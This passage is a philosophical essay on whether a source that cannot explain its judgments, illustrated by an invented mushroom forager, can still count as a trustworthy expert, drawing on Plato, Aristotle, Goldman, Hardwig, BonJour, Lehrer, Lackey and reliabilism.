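# Explanation as a test of expertise: can a source that cannot justify its claims still be right?

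## The problem of trusting a source one cannot check

People get most of their beliefs from others, such as doctors, weather forecasters, mathematicians, newspapers and now AI systems, and they often have no way to check what they are told. An old remedy is to ask the source of a claim for its reasons, and to withhold belief if it gives none. People disagree about how good this test is, because some sources are nearly always right but cannot give reasons, and some that explain fluently are often wrong.

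An invented example shows the difficulty. A forager has lived beside the same wood for thirty years, and she sorts her neighbours' mushrooms into two baskets, edible and poisonous. A laboratory once tested 400 mushrooms from both baskets and agreed with her about 398. Both mistakes were harmless mushrooms that she had called poisonous. Testing both baskets matters because a forager who called everything poisonous would never make anyone ill. When the neighbours ask how she tells, she says that the bad ones look wrong. She once tried to teach her grandson a rule, but every rule she came up with classed some poisonous mushrooms as edible. A visitor who knows nothing about mushrooms must decide whether to eat one that she has just called edible.

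### Right, justified, and understanding why

The forager is almost always right. A source's reliability is the share of its claims of a given kind, made in given conditions, that are true. The laboratory put hers at 99.5 per cent for sorting mushrooms from that wood.

It is harder to settle whether she is justified. Justification requires reasons for believing that a claim is true. If she has heard about the laboratory results, she has one such reason, which is that she is usually right. But that reason is about her, and it would apply equally to any mushroom in the basket. All she can say about this mushroom is that it looks fine.

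Understanding also requires grasping why something is so, well enough to apply it to new cases. The forager can identify new mushrooms of the kinds that grow in her wood. But on another continent, where a poisonous species resembles an edible one from home, she would have no way of noticing that her judgment had become unreliable.

The forager may not count as an expert. Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001), the starting point for much of the later philosophical work on the subject, defines a cognitive expert as someone who has a substantial body of true beliefs in a field, well beyond what most people have, and the skill to reach true answers to new questions in it. Goldman sets aside people who excel at a skill, such as violinists and billiards players, though he concedes that the boundary is not sharp. The forager is a borderline case, because her sorting is a knack, yet every mushroom she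 puts in her basket amounts to a claim that is true or false. Goldman also thinks that experts in the central sense know what the evidence in their field is and what its leading workers make of it, and she knows neither.

Goldman (2018) later proposed a more generous definition of expertise, based on what experts can do for laypersons with their special knowledge or skill. The forager plainly does something for her neighbours. According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Expertise* (2018), he also argued that year that computer algorithms such as Google's search engine are experts. If so, any conclusion about the forager also bears on machines.

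### What a request to explain can ask for

If the visitor says "Explain," he may be asking for one of three things. He may want a justification, which is a reason to believe that the mushroom is edible. He may want an explanation of the fact, such as the cause or mechanism that makes this mushroom edible when the one next to it would kill him. A good answer would mention a compound that destroys liver cells and that only the deadly one contains. Or he may want a self-report, which is an account of how the source reached its answer. A self-report is faithful if it matches what actually produced the answer.

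People who demand an explanation seldom say whether they want evidence that a claim is true or an account of why it is true, and a good answer to one request can be worthless as an answer to the other. A falling barometer justifies the belief that rain is coming but doesn't explain why. A toxicologist may be able to explain how a mushroom's poison works, down to the enzyme it blocks, and still be unable to pick the mushroom out of a basket. Explaining why something is true also assumes that it is true, so anyone who knows enough chemistry can give a fluent account of why a mushroom is poisonous even if it is harmless.

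The forager can offer a justification of a sort by pointing to the laboratory's results, but she cannot explain why a given mushroom is edible. Her self-report ("they look wrong") hardly counts as one. If she tells the neighbours that she goes by the smell, and they find that she sorts just as well with a heavy cold, then her self-report was sincere but unfaithful. The mushrooms she calls edible are still as safe as they were before she gave it. A source can also give a faithful self-report without any justification, as when it truthfully reports that it guessed.

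### Why nobody can check everything

The visitor can leave the mushroom on the table, but he cannot treat everything he hears that way. Philosophers use "testimony" to mean a claim that somebody has to accept or reject on a source's word. People rely on it from early childhood, for matters as slight as whether it is raining and as serious as where to find the nearest hospital (both examples are from *Universal Intellectual Trust*, 2012).

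In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) begins by listing things he believes without having the evidence for them: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding, that his irregular heartbeat is of a certain type. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, since "intellect is too small and life too short".

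Hardwig argues that it can be rational to believe a claim without having evidence for it. A layperson may have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe the claim, and Hardwig holds that this is enough. It is enough even if the layperson has never looked into the question, could not do so with any amount of training, cannot judge the expert's evidence and perhaps cannot follow it. If it were not enough, each person in a complex society would become less rational as people collectively learned more, because together they know far more that bears on any given belief than one person could take in. Someone who insisted on judging everything for himself would end up with crude and untested opinions. He could ask other experts about the first one, but he would then depend on them.

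Experts also depend on claims they cannot check. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper of the early 1980s with 99 authors, which reported on short-lived "charmed" particles. According to one author, about 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five regional groups then went through more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 events to isolate 47 of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was obtained. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require. Rolin, in *Trust in Science*, draws on a later paper of Hardwig's for the general point that gathering and analysing evidence often takes too much time or money for any scientist working alone. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something "vicariously", without possessing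 the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it, or the community of researchers knows it and no single member does.

Hardwig's later paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), describes such trust as "at least partially blind", and Goldman points out that Hardwig goes on to call it blind without the qualifier. Goldman objects that a novice who lacks the expert's reasons may still have his own reasons to think the expert has good ones. The objection is slightly puzzling, since Hardwig's 1985 argument depends on exactly that possibility. The two seem to disagree mainly about how strong a novice's reasons can be. Hardwig thought that a layperson who asked the right questions would catch only the more obvious quacks, and would generally have to know what doctors know to confirm a suspicion about his doctor. Goldman is more hopeful, and lists five kinds of evidence that a novice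 might use, from the experts' arguments to their past results.

Philosophers also disagree about what B's reasons support. Hardwig thinks they show only that A knows what he is talking about and are not evidence for p, because the case for p is no stronger after B hears about A than it was before. In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Almassi (2007) argues that we can accept our dependence on experts and avoid the paradoxes by rejecting Hardwig's repeated claim that he believes things without evidence. The forager's case favours Almassi, at least if "evidence" has its everyday meaning. A visitor who hears "edible" from someone who was right 398 times in 400 has more reason to believe the food is safe than he had before.

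The forager raises another problem for Hardwig. He holds that a sound chain of trust must end with somebody who possesses the evidence, and he thinks of experts as people who have carried out a sustained and systematic inquiry. The neighbours have excellent reasons to think that the forager is right, but much weaker reasons to think that she has good reasons. One can reply on Hardwig's behalf that the look of the mushroom is her evidence, even though she cannot put it into words. That may well be correct, but it implies that having reasons is different from being able to give them, and that a demand for an explanation directly tests only the ability to give them.

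### Default trust and rival experts

Some philosophers think the visitor could start to believe the forager without hearing about the laboratory. In 1993, Tyler Burge proposed the Acceptance Principle: a person may accept as true anything he understands that someone presents as true, unless he has stronger reasons not to. Burge thinks the principle holds a priori, so it does not rest on anyone's experience of how honest or well informed speakers tend to be. In *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, Graham (2018) sets out Burge's case and raises three doubts about it. Richard Foley reached a similar position in 1994 without stressing the a priori part. He thought it reasonable to let other people's opinions influence one's own even without special information that they are reliable.

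Goldman suspects that people adopt such principles because the alternative, inferring from experience that speakers are generally reliable, looks hopeless. Neither children nor adults seem to have checked enough of what they hear to do this. He is not sure that it is hopeless. A small child mostly hears about things in plain view, such as the cat or the toy under the piano, and can see that the speaker sees them too. The child might gather from this that people usually talk about what they are in a position to know. Goldman does not insist on this suggestion, and the visitor begins with some reason to believe the forager whether or not it is right.

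That reason can vanish quickly. Goldman imagines a man sitting in his parked car with his eyes shut while somebody calls out the make and colour of each passing car. He has no cause to doubt the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold, and so was in no position to know. The forager's shrug may not give the visitor the same cause for doubt, because it shows only that she cannot say how she knows, which is a different and perhaps lesser failing. Foley (2001), in *Self-Trust and the Authority of Others*, separates the question of whether a speaker believes what she says from that of how far her opinion should affect one's own. Only the second arises about the forager, because her shrug casts no doubt on her honesty.

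Suppose a lecturer who owns a shelf of field guides comes into the kitchen, examines the same mushroom, and says it is poisonous, fluently describing its gills and toxins. The Acceptance Principle gives the visitor some reason to believe the forager and some reason to believe the lecturer, but he cannot believe both. Goldman writes that principles of this kind are "of no help whatever" in such a case, and that everything depends on what the hearer can find out about the two speakers or about what other people think. Hardwig had conceded much the same, writing that when even the best experts disagree, the layperson must suspend belief or, if he cannot, settle the matter on some admittedly nonrational basis. The visitor can suspend belief and not eat the mushroom, but a patient whose surgeons disagree about an urgent operation does not have that option.

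### The novice's position

A hearer who has to choose between rival sources can sensibly ask each for its reasons. Goldman observes that the hearer cannot use justifications the sources leave unstated, but can use what they say in their own defence. However, what they say consists largely of further claims that the hearer cannot check.

Goldman calls a claim within a field of expertise esoteric if a novice cannot tell whether it is true from what he already knows, and exoteric if he can. Some claims are esoteric because the novice does not know the words, such as the lecturer's remark that the spores are inamyloid. He understands others but still cannot judge them, such as the claim that the deadly species grows under oaks. Even if he could verify every premise of an expert's argument, he would struggle to judge how strongly the premises support the conclusion. Asking an expert for an argument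 can therefore leave a novice with more to take on trust than he had before.

Whether a claim is esoteric depends on a person's position, which can change. Goldman's example is a forecast of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. The forecast is esoteric to people living in 2000, but on the day itself anyone there will be able to see whether it was right. Similarly, "This mushroom is edible" is esoteric to the visitor before he eats it but becomes exoteric within days. A statement about how the poison acts on the liver will probably stay esoteric to him however long he waits.

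A novice is someone who must decide whether to believe a claim in a field where he cannot judge it himself. Goldman adds that lack of time, money or ability keeps him from becoming an expert before he has to decide. Scientists can judge a colleague by comparing the colleague's opinions with their own, but a novice has no opinions in the field, or none that he trusts. Plato already raised this problem when he asked whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender.

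There are three views on what the visitor should conclude from the forager's inability to explain her judgments. The first is that an expert must be able to give reasons, so the forager has at most a knack. The second is that a good record is enough, so 398 out of 400 is reason to trust her whether or not she can explain it. The third is that an explanation is fallible evidence of competence, so a missing one should count against a source only as far as good explanations and true answers go together in that field. The choice between these views depends on whether people who are right can say why, whether listeners can tell a good explanation from a bad one, whether an AI system's explanation shows what it knows, and whether anyone can check a claim without understanding it.

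## The view that an expert must be able to give reasons

On the strictest of the three views, an expert must be able to explain why something is so, and the forager is therefore not an expert, however many mushrooms she sorts correctly. The view dates back to Athens in the fourth century BC and still has defenders. They argue that having reasons keeps people from losing a true belief, lets them apply it to new cases, exposes mistakes, and gives others something to challenge. They rarely claim that people who cannot explain themselves are usually wrong.

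### Craft and knack

In Plato's *Gorgias* (1925 translation, from *Plato in Twelve Volumes*), Socrates contrasts medicine with cookery. He calls medicine a craft (in Greek, *techne*) because doctors have studied the nature of the body they treat and the cause of what they do to it, and can explain both. Cooks rely on their memory of what usually pleases people and have not asked what pleasure is or what causes it, so he calls cookery only a "habitude", or knack. Earlier in the dialogue, he refuses to call anything a craft if its practitioners cannot state the cause of what they do.

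In the passage, cooks set out to please people and succeed. Socrates says that if a cook and a doctor competed before an audience of boys over which of them understood wholesome food, the doctor would starve. But cookery is a complicated example, because Socrates complains both that cooks cannot explain what they do and that they aim at pleasure when they should aim at health. Schmid (2020), in *Plato's Theory of the Arts in the Gorgias and in the Republic*, separates these complaints. On his reading, a scientific physician who set out to poison her patient would not have the true craft, and neither would a well-meaning folk healer who saved her patient without understanding how the treatment related to the human body. The forager is in the healer's position. She wants her neighbours to stay well, so only her inability to give reasons could disqualify her.

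A recent definition of expertise is close to this. In *What Do Experts Know?*, Fileva argues that true beliefs are not enough, since a layperson can collect plenty of them about cosmology by reading books. She thinks an expert also needs deeper understanding and the ability to form justified beliefs in the field without relying entirely on another expert. A coffee connoisseur must be able to judge a batch by tasting it, and a pathologist must be able to examine tissue for herself. The forager easily meets the second condition, since she asks nobody about her mushrooms, but she lacks the understanding. Fileva admits that laypeople mostly cannot tell who meets her conditions, and advises them to go by training, employment and professional recognition. The visitor in the kitchen therefore cannot use her definition as a test, even if it is correct.

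### Keeping a true belief in place

Plato presented both the requirement that experts give reasons and an early case against it. In the *Meno* (1924 translation), Socrates imagines two guides to Larissa, a town in northern Greece: one who has walked the road and knows it, and one who has never been there but has a correct opinion about which road to take. Socrates says the second is as good a guide as the first, as long as his opinion is correct. Meno objects that the man who knows will always find the way, while the man with the correct opinion will only sometimes find it. Socrates replies that someone whose opinion is always right will always be right. Meno then wonders why anyone should value knowledge more than correct opinion.

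Socrates answers with a legend about the sculptor Daedalus, whose statues ran away unless their owners fastened them. True opinions, he says, do nothing but good while they stay, but they soon escape from the mind unless one ties them down with "causal reasoning". *Text Analysis Presentation*, Haslanger's handout for an MIT philosophy course, uses a translation with the plainer phrase "an account of the reason why". Once tied down, according to Socrates, a true opinion becomes knowledge and stays put.

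Socrates does not say what makes a true opinion run away, but being contradicted could do it. Suppose both guides mean to go right at a fork, and a confident shepherd tells them to go left. One of them knows that the road on the right follows a river all the way to Larissa, so he looks for the river, sees it and goes right. The other has only his opinion to set against the shepherd's, so he may well give way and be wrong for the first time.

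On this argument, reasons matter mainly because they help people keep true beliefs over time. When both guides are right about the route, the one who can explain it gets travellers there no better than the other. But reasons can also make people hold on to false beliefs as firmly as true ones. A doctor with a mistaken theory of fever may go on bleeding his patients long after a doctor with no theory would have noticed that it wasn't helping. People can also keep true beliefs by other means. The forager, for example, has sorted mushrooms the same way for thirty years, apparently out of habit.

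Plato accepts that people who cannot explain their judgments can do a great deal of good. At the end of the *Meno*, Socrates says that statesmen such as Themistocles guided Athens by right opinion rather than knowledge. He compares them to soothsayers, who say many true things when inspired but "have no knowledge of anything they say". He calls such people divine, though it is hard to tell how far he means this as a compliment. His evidence that the statesmen lacked knowledge is that they could not make other people as capable as themselves. One can therefore deny that they were experts in government without saying that they governed badly.

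### Carrying a belief to new cases

Aristotle also links knowing and teaching in the *Metaphysics*. He distinguishes people of experience, who know that something is so, from people with a craft, who also know why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Episteme and Techne* sets out his medical example. A person of experience knows that a certain remedy helped Callias, Socrates and many others when they had a certain disease. A person with the craft judges that the remedy helps everyone of a certain type who has the disease, for instance phlegmatic people with a burning fever. Being phlegmatic is meant to be part of the reason for the fever, and so part of why the remedy works. A doctor who grasps this knows how to treat a phlegmatic stranger with the fever, even one who is otherwise unlike Callias.

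Aristotle says that people with experience succeed more than people who have only theory. A doctor has to cure an individual, such as Callias, rather than mankind in general, so a doctor who knows the general rule but fails to see that it covers the patient will often fail to cure him. Aristotle still considers the person who knows the cause wiser, and he compares manual workers who act from habit to fire, which burns without knowing what it does. He takes the ability to teach as the sign of knowledge.

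By that standard, the forager has no knowledge, since she could not find a rule to teach her grandson. But people can pass on a skill without stating any rule. Plato's *Laws* mentions doctors who learn medicine by obeying and watching their masters, and then treat patients. If the grandson sorted baskets beside his grandmother for ten years, he might learn to sort them as she does. He would probably not learn where that skill stops working, because she does not know either. Knowing the cause ought to help most there. Someone who knew which compound kills, and which features go with it, would at least have a question to ask in an unfamiliar wood.

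Aristotle's example also shows how this can go wrong. Modern medicine has abandoned the theory that divided people into phlegmatic and bilious types. An ancient doctor who explained his cures by it could state a general rule, apply it to new patients and teach it to pupils, and still be wrong about the cause. Aristotle would presumably say, fairly, that such a doctor did not really know the cause. But neither the doctor nor his patients could have found this out, and his ability to teach would have misled them. A doctor who relies on a false theory can also repeat the same mistake with many patients whom an experienced healer would have treated case by case.

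Alison Hills has given the most detailed modern account of what grasping a reason involves, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), and *Understanding Why* (2016). She treats understanding why something is so as a set of abilities. Suppose that p is true because of q. A person who understands why p can:

- follow someone else's explanation of why p, and give one in her own words;
- work out from q that p is true, or probably true, and pick out q as the explanation when she learns that p;
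- do the same in a similar case, where a slightly different fact q′ makes a slightly different claim p′ true.

Hills thinks that merely knowing why p takes much less. If someone believes a reliable friend who tells her that p is true because of q, then she knows why p. But she may be able to do little with that knowledge except repeat it.

Hills's character Eleanor enjoys meat but has begun to suspect that eating it raises a moral problem. Instead of thinking the matter through, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. Hills accepts that Eleanor now knows this. But if somebody asks her about leather shoes or oysters, she will have to ask her friend again. The mushroom visitor has the same problem even if the lecturer tells him that one mushroom is deadly because it contains a toxin that attacks the liver. He can repeat the reason, but he still cannot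 say anything about the next mushroom in the basket.

### Catching one's own mistakes

A person with no reasons for a belief cannot tell when it is wrong. Two well-known thought experiments isolate this problem by describing people who are always right but have no idea why. Both are arguments against reliabilism, which says roughly that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it.

Laurence BonJour's *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge* (1980) presents a thought experiment about several people who really are clairvoyant. The first few ignore evidence they should heed. Samantha, for instance, believes that the President is in New York although all the news reports, which are part of an official hoax, put him in Washington. Norman, who is introduced next, ignores no evidence. His clairvoyance is completely reliable under conditions that usually hold, but he has no evidence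 for or against the existence of such a power or his having it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City. He has no other evidence about where the President is.

BonJour expects readers to feel that Norman is not justified, and he supports this intuition with a dilemma. If Norman believes that he is clairvoyant, he has no reason to, and one unsupported belief cannot justify another. If he does not believe it, it is hard to see why he goes on believing something about the President that, as far as he can tell, came from nowhere. BonJour then supposes that Norman also believes, on fairly good but inconclusive ordinary evidence, that the Attorney General is in Chicago. Norman must stake a large sum, or perhaps somebody's life, on one of the two beliefs. It seems more sensible for him to bet on the belief about the Attorney General, even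 though his belief about the President comes from the more reliable source.

Keith Lehrer's version, in *Theory of Knowledge* (1990), replaces clairvoyance with a machine. A surgeon implants a device in the head of a man called Truetemp. The device contains an accurate thermometer and a computer that turns its readings into thoughts, so Truetemp regularly has correct thoughts about the temperature. He does not know about the device and is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, but he accepts each thought without ever checking a thermometer. One day he thinks that it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer says that Truetemp has correct information but does not know that it is 104 degrees, because he has no idea that the information is correct.

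Not everyone reacts to Truetemp as Lehrer did, and the same reader may react differently on different occasions. Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg reported in *The Instability of Philosophical Intuitions* (2008) that people were more willing to say that Truetemp knows the temperature after reading about someone who plainly did not know something, and less willing after reading about someone who plainly did. An intuition that changes with the previous example is weak support for a theory of knowledge. BonJour's bet may hold up better, because it concerns what Norman should do and does not depend on how people use the word "know".

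Both cases illustrate the problem about mistakes, because neither man has anything to compare his belief with. If Norman's clairvoyance failed, his beliefs would seem the same to him. If the tip of Truetemp's thermometer came loose, he would go on accepting its readings.

It's less clear that Norman and Truetemp need an explanation. Suppose that Norman kept a diary of his hunches for a year, checked them against the newspapers and found that they were always right. He still wouldn't know how he did it, but he would have a good reason to trust the next hunch, and the Attorney General would no longer be the better bet. Truetemp could get the same kind of reason by checking his beliefs against an ordinary thermometer for a month. The cases therefore support a demand for some justification, which a track record can provide, but they don't show that a source must be able to say what makes its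 claim true. They also don't count for much against the forager, who can point to her own good record.

An explanation has an advantage over a track record when results depend partly on luck. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alexander of Aphrodisias, an ancient commentator on Aristotle, discussed such cases. A carpenter whose house falls down has made a mistake, but a doctor can do everything her craft requires and still lose the patient by chance. The death therefore does not show whether she made a mistake, but her reasons for the treatment may. Without those reasons, she and her colleagues might need to treat many patients to tell a bad method from bad luck.

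### Giving other people something to challenge

In Plato's *Charmides* (1927 translation), Socrates asks how anyone could tell a true doctor from a false one. He says the examiner must find out whether what the doctor says about health and disease is true and whether what he does about them is right, and concludes that only another doctor would know enough medicine to do this. Similarly, the visitor could question the forager and the lecturer and learn very little about mushrooms from their answers. But he can still benefit from a test that other people carry out. A doctor who states her reasons gives other doctors the chance to object. The forager passed the test of what she does when the laboratory checked her baskets, but she has stated no reasons for anyone to examine.

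In the *Laws*, Plato considers what a patient gains from hearing reasons. An Athenian visitor to Crete describes two kinds of doctor. The slave doctor, who mostly treats slaves, never talks with a patient about his own complaint. He prescribes what experience suggests "as if he had exact knowledge", like a tyrant, and rushes off to the next patient. The free doctor asks how the disorder began, studies its nature, talks to the patient and his friends, and won't prescribe anything until he has convinced the patient. The Athenian and his companion agree that the free doctor's way is far better. The conversation has at least one medical use, since the doctor also gets information from the patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the free doctor explains himself partly to win the patient's cooperation with the treatment.

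Neither speaker says that the free doctor cures more people. Later in the dialogue, the Athenian says that if one of the untrained doctors overheard the free doctor explaining the whole nature of the body, he would burst out laughing and tell the free doctor that the patient "does not want to be made a doctor, but to get well". When asked whether the untrained doctor would be right, the Athenian says that perhaps he would. A patient may want both to understand and to recover, but someone with a high fever could reasonably care more about a doctor's success in curing people than his ability to explain the treatment.

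The philosopher Jennifer Lackey sides with the free doctor in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. She thinks people should always treat experts as advisers, whose word is evidence to weigh along with everything else the hearer knows. People who instead treat an expert as an authority let her word replace the reasons they already had, which they remember but no longer weigh.

The main argument for authority comes from Joseph Raz, and Linda Zagzebski has applied it to belief. If an expert makes fewer mistakes than I do, and I form my own opinion before giving hers some extra weight, I will sometimes adopt her view and sometimes overrule her. Where I agree with her, my rate of error falls to hers, but where I overrule her it stays as high as it was. To do as well as she does, I have to defer every time. Zagzebski supports the point with experiments on guessing. When a light flashes green 75 per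 cent of the time and red the rest, rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75 per cent of the time. People tend to guess green only about 75 per cent of the time, which makes them right only about 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

Lackey replies that a hearer can always follow an expert without giving up his own reasons. He could treat the expert's word as evidence so strong that it always outweighs the rest, and he would do just as well as the rat. She also asks what a churchgoer should do if a pastor he regards as a moral authority tells him that women are morally inferior to men. The churchgoer can recognize the claim as outrageous only by weighing it against everything else he knows, which he has agreed not to do. Zagzebski answers that a sufficiently outrageous claim can show that the speaker is not an authority, as when a physician prescribes 4,000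 pills an hour for life. Lackey points out that anyone who rejects the pills for this reason is already comparing the physician's word with his own background knowledge.

That seems right, and it rules out total deference. Her further claim is less secure. She says people would do better still by following an authority except when they know or are certain that the authority is wrong, or find what the authority says highly doubtful. This holds for knowledge, because nobody can know something false. But a patient may be certain, wrongly, that antibiotics will cure his cold. If novices are wrong more often than doctors when they feel certain, overruling the doctor in those cases will make them wrong more often, as Raz said it would.

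Treating experts as advisers also means expecting them to answer questions about their claims. Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, whose patient Derek has had severe abdominal pain. His scans arrive on her day off, and a very competent colleague, Nancy, reads them. Just before the appointment, Nancy has time to tell Matilda only that Derek has pancreatic cancer, without details or reasons. Matilda then tells Derek he has the disease. The diagnosis is correct, and Lackey accepts that Matilda knows it. But Lackey thinks Matilda should not have asserted it flatly as his doctor, because an expert has to be able to answer questions and challenges. Matilda could not have told Derek how large the tumour is or how sure the diagnosis is.

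The diagnosis is just as likely to be true as if Nancy had delivered it herself. The problem is how Matilda presents herself, and she could mostly fix it by saying that a colleague had read the scans and would explain them that afternoon. So the case supports Lackey's claim that there is something improper about asserting as an expert what one cannot defend. The case gives Derek no reason to doubt the diagnosis, except that talking to someone who had seen the scans might have revealed a mistake, such as another patient's name on the film.

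An obvious objection to the adviser model, which Lackey considers, is that many hearers cannot weigh the advice. Someone who asks a forensic scientist about gunshot residue may have no framework for judging her answer. Lackey replies, much as Goldman did to Hardwig, that the hearer may still have evidence about the scientist herself. She adds that he may give the scientist's word so much weight that he is almost bound to believe it. The reply works, but it concedes a good deal. A visitor who eats the mushroom based only on the forager's record is treating her as an adviser in Lackey's sense, even though she has given him no reasons about the mushroom.

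### Whether reasons matter apart from truth

We can imagine that the forager has a sister who is equally accurate, in every wood in the world and for life, but who can also explain each of her verdicts. A visitor who knew this and only wanted to avoid being poisoned would have no reason to prefer the sister. The arguments about stability, new cases and catching one's own mistakes would no longer apply, because the forager's beliefs would already be stable, hold good in new places and contain no more mistakes than her sister's. In those arguments, reasons matter as a means to true answers at other times and in other places, so anyone who had some other assurance of true answers could do without the reasons.

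The argument about challenge is only partly about truth. A colleague who hears the sister's reasons may spot a mistake before anyone eats the mushroom. But the visitor might prefer the sister even if there were no mistakes to spot, because he could learn about mushrooms from her and rely on her less next year. Lackey lists other qualities of a good adviser, such as patience and a willingness to listen, and says that a hearer can often recognise these when he cannot tell which of two experts is right. These qualities are a reason to enjoy consulting someone, but they do little to settle who is right. She does point out that an adviser's manner can affect what people believe. A dogmatic ethics consultant in a hospital may tell a family many true things and still leave them with fewer true beliefs, because they feel bullied and stop listening.

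Reasons for requiring an explanation that have nothing to do with truth matter more in ethics. Hills thinks that if Eleanor gives up meat because her friend says she should, she does the right thing but not for the reasons that make it right, and cannot justify herself to anyone who asks. Bernard Williams, whom Lackey quotes, thought it absurd that a student who had not followed a professor's moral reasoning might have reason to accept its conclusion on the professor's authority. But a man who refuses a deadly mushroom because the forager told him to has done everything that could be expected of him. So an argument for requiring reasons that works for moral advice may not apply to a diagnosis or a weather forecast.

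The four arguments also differ in whether the source has to put its reasons into words. A reason can steady a forager's belief, guide her in a new wood or help her notice that something is wrong, even if she could never state it. Someone who thinks that the look of a mushroom is the forager's reason can therefore accept the first three arguments in full and still deny that her inability to explain counts against her. The requirement that an expert be able to *give* reasons rests mainly on the argument about challenge, because other people need to hear a reason before they can challenge it.

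### Children, animals and skilled workers

The standard objection to this view is that it denies knowledge to too many creatures. A three-year-old knows that her mother is in the next room, and a dog knows where its bowl is. Neither could defend the belief, and the dog could not understand a request for reasons. Many skilled workers also seem to know things they cannot explain, though how often this is true is an empirical question.

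One reply is that the view applies only to expertise, and that knowledge in general can require much less. Nobody consults a three-year-old as an authority on where people are. This answers the examples of the child and the dog fairly well, but not the example of the skilled workers, since people consult them all the time. Not everyone can give this reply, either, because the *Meno* makes the account a condition of knowledge itself, and BonJour and Lehrer were writing about justified belief and knowledge rather than expertise.

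Defenders of the stricter version can say that the child and the dog have something valuable that falls short of full knowledge. Socrates said this about right opinion, and Lehrer said it about Truetemp's correct information. Ernest Sosa was more generous in *Knowledge and Intellectual Virtue* (1985), where he distinguished animal knowledge, which doesn't require a view of how one came by it, from reflective knowledge, which does. On Sosa's terms, the forager knows that the mushroom is edible in the way a dog knows where its bowl is, and her neighbours can still rely on that knowledge when deciding whether to eat it.

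Another reply is that children and animals do have reasons. The child who hears her mother's voice has a reason to believe that her mother is there, whether or not she can say so. Norman has no such reason, which may be why he seems so much worse off than she does. But this reply makes the requirement easy to meet. If a look or a sound is enough, the forager has reasons too, and defenders of the view have to explain why an expert should need more.

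Defenders of this view can answer that, for many skilled workers, someone else has the reasons. A nurse who follows a dosage chart may be unable to justify the numbers, but a pharmacologist can, and the nurse knows whom to ask if a patient reacts badly. Even the slave doctors had masters who might have understood the treatments. This fits Hardwig's idea that a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence. The answer doesn't help with the forager, because she isn't relying on anyone else who has the evidence. Laboratory tests can show which of her mushrooms are poisonous and why, but not how she knew.

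## The view that a good record is enough

On the second view, the visitor has enough reason to eat what the forager calls edible if people have checked enough of her verdicts and found nearly all of them right, even though nobody can say how she knows. Someone who holds this view can still welcome an explanation, but doesn't need one before believing her.

The theory behind this view is reliabilism, which BonJour's and Lehrer's thought experiments target. Goldman set out one version, process reliabilism, in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, quote his definition of a reliable process as one with a tendency "to produce beliefs that are true rather than false". Seeing something close up in good light has this tendency, unlike wishful thinking.

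Smart, James and colleagues (2020) illustrate the theory in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* with an example from the philosopher Richard Feldman. A novice and an expert birdwatcher both correctly believe that a bird they see is a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing, while the expert is matching the bird against her memory of many species. Only the expert's belief is justified, even if all she can say is that she knows her birds. On this theory, a belief's justification depends on where the belief came from, whether or not the believer can tell anyone about it, so children, dogs and skilled workers can have justified beliefs without being able to give reasons for them.

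Taken strictly, the 1979 theory does not require anybody to know that the process is reliable. The Norman and Truetemp cases are meant to show that the theory therefore counts too many beliefs as justified. It also doesn't help the visitor, who cannot act on reliability that nobody has measured. So the view that a record is enough must also require the hearer to have evidence of the record. The visitor's belief is justified only once he hears about the laboratory, even though the forager's own belief may have been justified for thirty years.

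### How a novice can check a record

Goldman thinks past results may be the best evidence a novice can get, but he points out that checking someone's old answers requires knowing the right answers, which a novice doesn't.

Goldman's solution is that esoteric claims can become exoteric, as the forecast of the Santa Fe eclipse will. If someone repeatedly makes claims that novices cannot judge at the time but later see were right, they can infer that she has some special way of knowing, even if they never learn what it is. Goldman says the same of repairs. An onlooker may have no idea what will fix a broken air conditioner, a car or a sick body, but he can watch someone apply the treatment and see whether it works. Goldman adds that it should work faster than leaving the thing alone, which matters a lot in medicine because most colds go away on their own.

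He also explains why such successes are unlikely to be luck. A patient is in effect asking which of tens of thousands of medicines will help, and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon had to choose among indefinitely many series of steps. Someone who guesses has one chance in 1,024 of getting ten yes-or-no questions right in a row, but only one chance in 10,000 of picking, on a single try, the one medicine that works out of 10,000. A few right answers to open questions can therefore be stronger evidence against luck than a long run of right answers to yes-or-no questions.

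The argument is weaker when many answers would work. If 500 of the 10,000 medicines relieve a headache, a blind guess succeeds one time in twenty. How the novice learned of the record also matters. If 1,024 people each guess ten coin tosses, on average one will get all ten right, and will look like an expert to anyone who has not heard about the other 1,023.

Few novices will check an expert's record, and Goldman admits that jurors have no chance to look up the past results of expert witnesses. But a few checked records can support trust in many more people, because the checked experts can vouch for colleagues and train others, who probably use similar methods. This inference is weaker when nobody can say what the skill consists of. The forager's grandson may have learned her confidence without her skill at identifying mushrooms, so the laboratory would have to test his baskets separately.

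### What 300 correct verdicts prove

The visitor mostly cares about one kind of mistake, a poisonous mushroom in the edible basket. Suppose 300 of the laboratory's 400 mushrooms came from that basket. All 300 were edible, since both of the forager's mistakes were in the other basket.

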